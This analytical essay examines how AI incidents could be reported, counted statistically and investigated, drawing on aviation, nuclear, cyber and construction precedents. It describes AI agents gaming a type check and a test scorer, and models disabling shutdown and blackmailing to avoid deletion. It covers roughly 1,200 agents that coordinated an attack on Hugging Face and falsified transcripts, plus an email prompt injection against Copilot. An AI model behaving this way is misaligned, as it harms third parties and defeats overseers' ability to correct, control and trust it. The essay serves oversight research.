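SAFE also offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Its supporters expect companies to take part anyway, because security teams already share information about attacks. An Nvidia executive told Axios in August, before California sued OpenAI, that there had been very little pushback. But information about an outside attacker mostly embarrasses the attacker, whereas a report to SAFE may describe the company's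 own product breaking into someone else's computers. Randolph thinks aviation companies needed protection from enforcement before they would share information, and ASRS had the same experience. In September SAFE was still a proposal, although the Alliance had moved to the Linux Foundation and hoped to include model developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

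### Choosing what to investigate

The obvious rule, investigating the events that did the most harm, leaves the choice largely to luck. It would have passed over the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse and the Eastwind flight whose captain survived to describe how his rudder pedal behaved. It would also spend investigators' time on harmful events with familiar causes, such as drunk-driving crashes. The rule does have two advantages. It is hard to manipulate, because a company cannot easily reclassify a death, and it meets the public's expectation that someone will explain a disaster.

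A second rule is to choose which incidents to investigate by their potential harm, as the NRC does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, goes partway by counting an event as an incident if it could have caused harm, even if it did not. Without a risk model, though, people have to judge the potential harm themselves. Almost anything a capable agent does without permission could end in catastrophe if someone imagines enough further steps, so a board that accepts every such story has no way to choose. If the board defers to the developer, the decision goes to the party with the most reason to call the event minor. Even a good risk model can rank the most instructive case near the bottom, as the scores for the 1970s show.

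Choosing incidents by novelty would probably have helped with Davis-Besse, if somebody had noticed that the operators' mistake was new. It suits AI fairly well, since new models can fail in new ways. But it misses old problems that are getting worse. The NRC found no new ways for components to fail in its 2015 to 2024 data, so a board that looked only for new mechanisms might have found nothing to investigate. Yet from 2022 to 2024 the NRC recorded 16 precursors involving emergency generators, tying the program's highest three-year total. Similarly, O-ring damage on the space shuttle was already familiar years before it destroyed Challenger.

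A board could reserve some investigations for each rule and choose a few cases at random. The random cases would mostly be dull, but only they could show what the rules were missing. The board should choose all its cases from the raw reports rather than from a shortlist from the developers.

### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States recently tried an investigating board for cybersecurity incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered it created in 2021, and it began work in February 2022. Its members were government officials and private experts who kept their other jobs. It could recommend changes but could not compel anyone to hand over evidence.

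The board finished three reviews. The first covered Log4Shell, a flaw in a piece of free software used all over the internet. The board expected the flaw to remain in some systems for a decade or more. The second covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who got into large companies with simple tricks such as taking over employees' phone numbers. The third covered a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, in which hackers linked to China read the messages of senior US officials.

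Only the third review investigated a single incident in depth, in the sense used here. The board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It never learned how the hackers obtained the digital key they used to get in, because Microsoft did not know. The review still produced specific recommendations about how cloud companies should store and replace such keys, so an investigation can be useful without explaining everything. It also took well under a year, faster than most NTSB investigations.

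The board's choice of cases was less reassuring. Biden's order told it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used a company's software updates to get into several federal agencies. The administration gave it Log4Shell instead, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds. There may have been good reasons, since other bodies had looked at SolarWinds and Log4Shell was urgent. But a SolarWinds review could also have examined how the government, to which the board answered, had missed the intrusion for months.

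The Cyber Safety Review Board's fourth case was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. The reasons given in the memo were to stop the misuse of resources and focus on national security, Security Magazine's *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* (2025) reported. Fifteen members of the review board lost their seats, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

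The Salt Typhoon review was still at an early stage. One dismissed member said the board had taken a few years to work out how to investigate, and a former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Such experience is hard to recover from interview notes, and an AI board would also need time to build it.

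The NTSB is harder to abolish because Congress established it by statute and gave it its own staff and the power to demand evidence. The statute did not stop Trump from removing its vice chairman in 2025, but the agency's investigations continued, including the one into that January's midair collision over Washington.

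## How much can counts show when there are only a few developers?

Most versions of the combined approach use counts to choose which cases to investigate. At the pace of July to October 2026, four developers would disclose about 90 unauthorised agent actions a year. A regulator that sorted them by developer and by five types of failure would have 20 categories, averaging four or five reports a year each. Counts that small often double or halve by chance.

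### How many reports it takes to notice a change

The Poisson distribution describes how much a count varies by luck alone when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is *m* a year, the probability of exactly *k* events in a given year is *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ/*k*!, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1.

Suppose a regulator expects four reports a year of agents breaking into other companies' computers. The formula gives a 20% chance of exactly four reports and a 93% chance of between one and seven, so even seven reports in a year would not be very surprising.

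The regulator wants an alarm that goes off when agents become more dangerous, and it will accept a false alarm in at most 5% of years. A threshold of eight reports would produce false alarms in 5.1% of years, so the regulator has to set it at nine, which produces them in 2.1%. If the true rate then doubles, from four expected reports a year to eight, the count will reach nine in only about 41% of years. The regulator will probably miss the change in the first year, and it has a 35% chance of missing it two years running.

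The probability that a test detects a real change is its statistical power, and it grows quickly with the expected count:

| Expected reports | Alarm rings at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance it rings if the rate rises by half | Chance it rings if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2% | 15% | 41% |
| 12 | 19 | 4% | 44% | 87% |
| 40 | 52 | 4% | 86% | over 99.9% |

Statistical power grows with the expected count because random variation is roughly the square root of that count. With four expected reports, the variation is about two, or half the total. With 40, it is about six, or less than a sixth of the total, so the alarm threshold can be set at 30% above the average instead of more than double it.

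A regulator that expects four reports a year could wait three years to collect 12, but by then the developers would have replaced the models it was worried about. It could also merge ten categories into one to get 40 reports a year. That would give it a reliable signal that agent incidents of some kind were rising, but the signal would be too vague for an engineer to act on.

The 5% limit is only a convention. If an alarm leads only to a short inquiry, a regulator could reasonably set the threshold at six reports. The alarm would then go off in 81% of years when the rate had doubled, but also in 21% of years when it hadn't changed. Across 20 categories, that means about four needless inquiries a year, which a well-staffed board could probably handle.

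In practice, the regulator's task is harder because it doesn't know that the expected number is four. It has to estimate that number from earlier years, whose counts also varied by chance. If it receives four reports one year and eight the next, it cannot conclude much. Even if nothing has changed, when two years total 12 reports, eight or more will fall in the second year 19% of the time.

Small counts are even worse at confirming that a safeguard works. Suppose the developers make a fix that cuts the expected number of reports from four a year to two. A year with one report would not show an improvement at the 5% level, because 9% of years would have one report or none even without the fix. Only a year with no reports would meet that threshold, and if the fix has halved the rate, the chance of such a year is 14%.

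### Three ways to double a count

The number of reports a regulator can expect is:

expected count = true rate × exposure × share reported

With exposure measured in runs, the true rate is the number of incidents per run. The share reported is the fraction of incidents that reach the regulator. These invented figures show how a change in any one of them can double the count:

| | Incidents per million runs | Millions of runs | Incidents that happen | Share reported | Expected reports |
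|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Agents become more dangerous | 4 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| People use agents more | 2 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Companies report more | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Agents become more dangerous and companies report less | 4 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 4 |

The regulator cannot tell from the counts alone which of these has happened. More reports wouldn't help. If the count rose from four million to eight million, the regulator could rule out chance but still wouldn't know which of the three had doubled. The last row is the most worrying because incidents double while the count stays the same.

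Each explanation calls for a different response. If agents have become more dangerous per run, something about the new models or their safeguards needs fixing. If people are using agents more, incidents have still doubled, but the safeguards work as well as before. If companies are reporting a larger share of incidents, the increase is probably good news for the regulator.

The share of incidents that gets reported can change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that four people, excluding anonymous contributors, had submitted half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. If one of them stopped contributing, the annual total might fall noticeably. New laws can increase reporting. New York's reporting duty takes effect in January 2027, so a rise in reports that year might reflect only companies' compliance with it.

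Regulators can remove some of these distortions by comparing each company's mix of reports with everyone else's, as drug regulators do with side effects, but this needs many more than four reports in a category. With too few reports, the regulator has to measure both exposure and the share of incidents that are reported. Developers know how many runs they carry out, so a law could require them to disclose the number. The share of incidents reported is much harder to find out. If California is right that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents and admitted more than 80 to investigators, the public share was at most about a third, and counting the incidents that OpenAI never noticed would lower it further.

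### When incidents are not independent

The Poisson calculation assumes that incidents are independent. But agents built on the same model tend to behave alike, and agents in the same test environment can all find the same flaw in it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study that applies criminology to the 2026 incidents, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used a shared message board in the July attack on Hugging Face and about 700 joined the attack. The study counts a departure by a coordinated group of agents once, so it records the attack as a single incident, whereas counting each participating agent would give about 700.

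*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Either unit is defensible, but figures that use different units cannot be combined.

Clustering also makes false alarms much more common. Suppose that the four reports expected each year all come from flaws in test environments, and that each flaw produces four reports before someone fixes it. On average, then, one flaw appears each year. Two flaws produce only eight reports, so an alarm set at nine will go off when three or more flaws appear in a year. That happens by chance in 8% of years, almost four times as often as the regulator intended.

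To bring the false-alarm rate back below 5%, the regulator must wait for a fourth flaw, which means 16 reports. If flaws become twice as common, the count reaches that threshold in only 14% of years, compared with 41% when the reports were independent. Counting flaws instead of reports would give a more accurate total, but the power would still be 14%, because there was only about one independent event a year before the increase.

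A cluster can still help an analyst decide where to look. If four reports all mention the service that fetches software packages, the analyst has reason to inspect that service, even though four reports are little evidence of whether the overall danger is growing.

New models also change what the regulator is counting. If a developer replaces its model every four months, four reports a year become one or two per model. Suppose the latest model is twice as likely to break into other systems as the one before. An alarm for that model alone would have to be set at four reports, and there would be only a 28% chance of reaching that number before the model was replaced. The regulator could pool several models, but then a fall in the total might mean that the new model was safer or that few customers had switched to it yet.

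Incident categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on the AI methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A regulator will eventually need to update its categories to keep counting the right things, but it then can't properly compare its new counts with those from earlier years.

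### What construction companies learned from counting injuries

Construction companies have far more experience with small counts than AI developers do. For nearly 50 years they have judged safety mainly by the total recordable incident rate. This is the number of injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal work. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers who have a recordable case in a year. Clients use it to choose contractors, and companies use it to judge managers.

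Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) collected 15 years of monthly data on injuries, deaths and working hours from ten construction companies for *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. They fitted several statistical models to each company's record, kept the best-fitting one, and tested how well it predicted data they had held back. They also used simulations to estimate how much of the result came from luck. They attributed 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate to chance. Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data.

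The 96% to 98% figure may overstate how random injuries are. Hallowell and colleagues explain it by saying that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. But a model can also fail to predict injuries because it lacks relevant information, such as a change of site manager. The researchers also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, although deaths are so rare that a weak association would have been hard to detect.

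The size of their dataset is also odd. They put it at 3.26 trillion working hours, which would mean that the ten companies together employed more than 100 million full-time workers throughout the 15 years. By comparison, the 61 organisations in the Construction Industry Institute's *2025 Safety Summary Report* (2026) recorded a total of 1.9 billion hours in 2024. I suspect that "trillion" should be "billion", which would give each company a more believable workforce of about 11,000.

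They also make a simpler argument that doesn't depend on that dataset. They compare two imaginary companies, one with seven injuries in 980,000 hours and the other with 24 in six million. The first has a rate of 1.4 and the second 0.8, so a client would probably think the second was much safer. But with so few injuries, the first company's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.95 and the second's from 0.54 to 1.19, so the difference may be due to luck. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 with confidence to one decimal place.

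These calculations assume that injuries are independent and that the risk per hour stays steady over long periods. Both assumptions are more plausible for building workers than for AI agents, so AI incident counts are probably even less reliable. A regulator also cannot wait 100 months, which is more than eight years and about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

Hallowell and colleagues recommend looking for standard measures of safety that can be taken much more often than injuries occur.

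### Counting runs inside each company

Supporters of counting can use that recommendation to make their best reply, which is that even a few developers can supply many observations. Each developer runs an enormous number of agents and can measure how often they misbehave per run, instead of waiting for an incident serious enough to report.

Suppose a developer gives its current model 100,000 tasks, and in 40 of them the agent uses a password it had no permission to use. The developer then gives the same tasks to its next model. If the new model is no worse, the developer can expect about 40 cases again, and an alarm set at 52 will almost certainly ring if the true rate has doubled. The power is the same as for a regulator that expects 40 reports a year, but the developer might get its answer in days and before releasing the model. (This treats the first model's 40 as exact. In reality the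 developer would need a somewhat larger sample, since that figure also contains some luck.)

Counting per run also solves the exposure problem, because the developer knows how many tasks it set. If the agent never misbehaves in 300,000 independent runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate for tasks like those is below about one in 100,000.

Small samples give imprecise estimates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. That is about 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5% to 14%. The testers had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. Larger samples can mislead too if the runs are not independent, because a million runs in one faulty test environment may reveal little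 beyond the fault itself.

A regulator that wanted to rely on rates per run would need three things, the first of which is logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that many companies do not keep records of interactions for long, because storage costs money or their privacy policies forbid it. Confidentiality agreements can also stop companies from sharing logs with outside investigators.

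The companies would also have to agree on definitions. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found them inconsistent with one another, often with no way to share data. Even "run" is ambiguous. One company might record a three-day project by 100 cooperating agents as one run, while another records it as 100 runs or several thousand. A rate per hour of agent activity might be easier to compare, though a fast agent can do more in an hour than a slow one.

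Finally, someone outside the company would need enough access to check the numbers. An automated monitor would have to read most of the transcripts, so the measured rate would depend on the monitor's accuracy. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 runs contain a real violation, and that the monitor catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent runs. About 100 of its roughly 110 flags will be false. If the developer then makes the monitor stricter or more lenient, the count will change even though the agents' behaviour has not. Outsiders could test for this by adding transcripts with known violations and seeing how many the monitor catches.

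Even with perfect access, a count would leave out failures that nobody has defined. A monitor that looks for stolen passwords may not notice agents leaving one another messages in a software repository, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Many of those were presumably ordinary service failures, but they show how much monitoring can miss even in a business that watches its systems closely.

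This limitation matters a lot for early warning, because a failure that someone has already defined is usually not very new. Rates per run are therefore more useful for showing that a known problem is getting worse than for revealing an unknown one. Counting and in-depth investigation can work together if the developer keeps its logs. Once someone notices a new kind of behaviour, the developer can search old transcripts to find out how common it was and when it began.

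A company's own counts also miss much of what happens outside it. Customers may run agents on their own computers, and the signs of trouble may be in the records of a cloud provider or of the organisation whose systems the agent entered. Counts of reports from these outside sources would still be small and incomplete.

### Why anonymity is difficult with about five companies

Promising confidentiality is one way to increase the share of incidents that people report. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a report can damage a company's reputation by associating it with unsafe agents, and suggests that confidential systems like those in aviation could make companies more willing to report.

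NASA can hide each reporter among thousands of others. If only five companies could have sent a report, someone who knew nothing else would have a one-in-five chance of guessing the source. Most details would improve those odds. For example, if the report described a type of test that only two of the five carry out, and one of those two had paused its training that week, the source would probably be the other.

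An employee who reports without the company's permission has even less protection. The public may not be able to tell who sent the report, but the company might, because perhaps only a dozen people there knew what had happened.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI agent incidents, suggests leaving narrative text out of standard reports and using categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. The Construction Industry Institute puts a warning symbol beside some figures that come from fewer than three companies. Three is also a sensible minimum for confidentiality, because if a published total covers only two companies, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's.

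Applying that rule to five AI developers would remove much of what makes reports useful. The regulator could not publish figures for individual companies, and it would have to merge or withhold any type of failure that only one or two of them had reported. A new failure is likely to appear at one company first, so the rule would hide the reports that could give the earliest warning. Removing the narrative would also make reports less useful, because another developer could not learn from a ticked "unauthorised access" box which part of its test environment to check.

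The European Union's aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, require authorities to remove identifying details, and limit punishment for people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites these rules as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment. Removing names would achieve little when there are only a few AI developers, but limits on punishment could still work because they do not depend on keeping the source secret.

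The organisation that receives the reports could also turn each one into a test and send it to every developer at once. A request to check whether agents can leave messages in a software repository need not reveal that any developer's agents have done so. Competitors might still guess which developer's report led to the test, but they could fix the problem without knowing that.

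## Can the cause of a single AI incident be established?

To turn an incident into a useful test for other developers, somebody has to work out why it happened. Air-crash investigators work from wreckage, recordings and experiments on surviving parts, but they can't put the same crew back in the cockpit with no memory of the crash and watch what they do. An AI investigator can do something close to that if the developer still has the model. Researchers call this work model forensics.

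### Reading, rerunning and changing one thing

Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it thought the code was slowing the system down, the developer can simply make it ask before deleting anything. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will probably find a way around that rule, and the developer needs stronger, more expensive controls. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers in model forensics, uses this example to argue that developers need to know why a model acted before they choose a remedy. It distinguishes a mistake, in which the model causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which the model knowingly acts against the user's intentions.

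Investigators usually begin with the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model wrote before it acted. It can suggest explanations that nobody would have guessed, but it can also mislead. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a set of earlier case studies, includes a test in which the model Kimi K2.5 sometimes blew the whistle on a company by email. The model's justifications endorsed many motives at once. Ethics was not the motive it cited most often, but removing the ethical content from the situation changed its behavior the most.

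The next step is to rerun the model from a chosen point in the transcript. Models choose their words partly at random, so a rerun may turn out differently, and a hundred reruns show how often the action happens. Investigators can also restart from earlier and later points to find out when the action became likely.

They can then change one feature of the situation and keep everything else the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent uses a stolen password in 20 of 100 reruns. The investigator deletes a sentence from its instructions that told it to finish the job at any cost, and the agent then uses the password in only five of 100. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100, so the sentence probably contributed. The engineers who studied the Boeing 737's rudder could test a valve repeatedly in this way, but they could not test the pilots.

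All of this depends on recreating the incident, so the developer must have kept at least the transcript and a copy of the files the agent was working on. Even then, if the agent used a live website that has since changed, investigators may need another model to simulate the website's replies.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the randomness in a model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. This limit matters more for explaining one event than a tendency. If an agent steals a password in 20% of reruns, investigators can learn what raises or lowers that figure, but there may be no further reason why the original run was one of the 20%. Investigators may also need tens of thousands of reruns to see a rare behaviour even once.

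### Why Kimi skipped the type check

Kimi K2 Thinking is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025.

The model-forensics researchers gave Kimi a simple programming job, which was to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small file. The check looks for type errors, which are places where the code uses the wrong kind of data, such as a name where it needs a number. It blocks changes while any errors remain, and the library already contained a great many. Kimi could either fix them all or disobey its instructions and get its file past the check without fixing them. It evaded the check in 13% of runs.

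Its chain of thought often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggested laziness. But it also sometimes reasoned that its own approach was more proper than the user's, so it might have misunderstood what the user wanted. The researchers worked out what each explanation predicted and tested the predictions:

| Possible explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
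| Kimi was avoiding the work | With fewer errors to fix, it will evade the check less often | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| Kimi thought it should leave the errors alone | When someone describes the situation to it as an outsider, it will sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knew the developer would disapprove | If it can choose how much of its work a reviewer sees, it will choose a narrow review more often after evading the check | It showed no such preference |

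The researchers concluded that Kimi was avoiding effort and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. *Model Incrimination*, the full paper on this work, explains that nobody can look up a model's true reason for doing something, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

The finding of laziness seems well supported, because two different tests point to it. The finding on misalignment is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge. Kimi may have recognised that it was in a test, found the choice of reviews confusing, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide one. The finding also doesn't fit well with the essay's definition of misalignment. Kimi never advised an outsider to leave the errors, so it may well have known that its workaround was not what the user wanted. Under that definition, a model that knowingly takes a shortcut in the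 open is misaligned, though most people would worry about it much less than about one that hides the shortcut.

A developer can use the result without settling this point. If the model cuts corners more often as the work gets more tedious, the developer can watch it more closely on long, dull jobs.

### Innocent explanations

Alarming behaviour has often turned out to have a less alarming cause, and the essay lists ten examples. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even when their instructions forbade it. This looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first.

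Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. The prompt told the models to consider what their situation implied for their ability to keep pursuing their goals. Removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. This is only partly reassuring, since 18% is still a high rate and a real user might write a similar prompt.

The ten examples can't show how often alarms are false, because the researchers chose them to make this point. They are still a good reason to investigate before announcing that a model has turned against its developer. But investigators who have seen confusion explain many cases may start to accept that explanation too readily. According to the essay, a capable misaligned model would probably act where it had an innocent explanation available.

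### Causes and the records needed to find them

Confusion or laziness may explain the model's behaviour, but an incident usually has causes outside the model too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which borrows from the study of human error in aviation, divides causes into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one task to the next, such as its training data, training methods, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. "Cognitive" here refers to visible flaws in behaviour and doesn't imply that models think as people do.

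The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed may have had three causes. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks rather than stopping to ask. The practice form would not load, while the model could reach the real website. The model also may not have understood that the form it found was real. Each cause would call for a different fix, and Anthropic could block the website without knowing whether the other two contributed.

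Even the developer may not be able to tell which system factors caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have together caused the flattery.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep three kinds of records and make them available to investigators:

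- **Activity logs:** everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including its reasoning, with times.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version of the model, its settings, a history of changes and, for severe incidents, access to the model itself.
- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, any errors, and the state of the tool before and after.

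Such records may not last long enough. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. Under a 30-day rule, the transcript of the false tip to the Philadelphia police would have disappeared six weeks before anyone knew to look for it. However, a company may keep records of its own tests for longer.

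Without the records, people may know exactly what happened but not why. In 2025 security researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but public information does not show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised they were malicious and followed them anyway.

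### Inside the Hugging Face attack

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, outsiders got to see far more of these records than developers usually share. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

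OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into practice programs by using a specified flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators did not intend any of the tasks to be impossible, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed they could leave one another messages in the service that supplied their software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

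On the evening of July 8, an agent used this service to ask for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there, and by July 13 about 1,200 had taken part. They divided the work, appointed coordinators and made rules for vetoing one another's plans. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents left their tasks to join in. About 700 took part in the attack. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

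Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly looking for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the test's scorer, rather than for the answers to the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

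To examine motives, the investigators had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help their fellow agents. Most agents received more than one of these labels. The scorer was labeled the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully and thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, so the exact split is not very reliable.

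The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined particular steps for ethical reasons, and at least one declined to join. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. This was misalignment rather than a mistake by the essay's definition.

Wijk and colleagues published these findings on August 26, about six weeks after the attack ended, which is much sooner than an NTSB report normally appears. The findings are specific enough for a developer to act on, by removing impossible tasks from its tests and stopping agents from communicating through shared software.

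The investigation moved so quickly that it nearly ended with much less complete evidence. OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, they looked at 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to an agent in that set, so most of the activity was probably missing. OpenAI then ran a broader search. With the larger set, the investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent, and they also learned that some of the transcripts contained false entries.

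### What the investigators could not test

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This sensible precaution ruled out the kind of experiment that made the Kimi case convincing. Nobody could tell the agents how the scorer really worked, or give them only solvable tasks, and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

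The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could use this model, but none of the main analyses they describe involved rerunning it under changed conditions. Their account of the agents' motives therefore rests on reading the chains of thought and messages, and nobody has tested it by experiment. A full rerun would be difficult anyway, because the 1,200 agents read one another's messages, and one different message early on could change what hundreds of them did later.

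The records were also imperfect. Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, apparently while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, easily spotted falsifications, but noted that more skilful ones might leave no trace. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from clues, such as an agent looking up the date.

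Many of the transcripts were also millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators had another copy review the episode, and it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action.

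The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. They also said they could not have covered so much material in the time without the model. Human readers could check a larger random sample, or investigators could use a model from another company. Neither would remove the problem entirely, but a second model might make different mistakes.

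### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. The investigators could describe the terms of their work and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

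The scope left out three subjects that METR, the day before the agreement, had recommended investigating in such cases: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and developers might correct it. These omissions matter a lot for early warning because a regulator mostly wants to know what might happen next. The NTSB's report on the Boeing 737 that lost its door plug would have been far less useful if it had established that four bolts were missing but had not examined what happened at the factory.

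Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to the arrangement. "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release," he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Mother Jones. He added that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, cited the same report when he opened a Senate investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, including why the company had continued testing after it saw signs of trouble. His use of it suggests the report was not simply good publicity for OpenAI.

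METR does not appear to have answered Casar directly, but it had already discussed its independence in its report. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also acknowledged in the report that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but the investigators stood by their conclusions.

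This is unusually candid, and it partly supports Casar. Investigators who will need a company's permission to investigate the next incident have a reason to be tactful about this one. The NTSB also relies on companies for expertise, but it doesn't need their permission to investigate.

The terms on which outside reviewers can see and publish a company's evidence vary between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing.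 According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other companies speed up AI development too.

Neither of those projects was an incident investigation. METR's inquiry into the incidents involving Anthropic's models, announced in September 2026, is separate from its November assessment, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry by mid-November.

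### Whether one copy speaks for all

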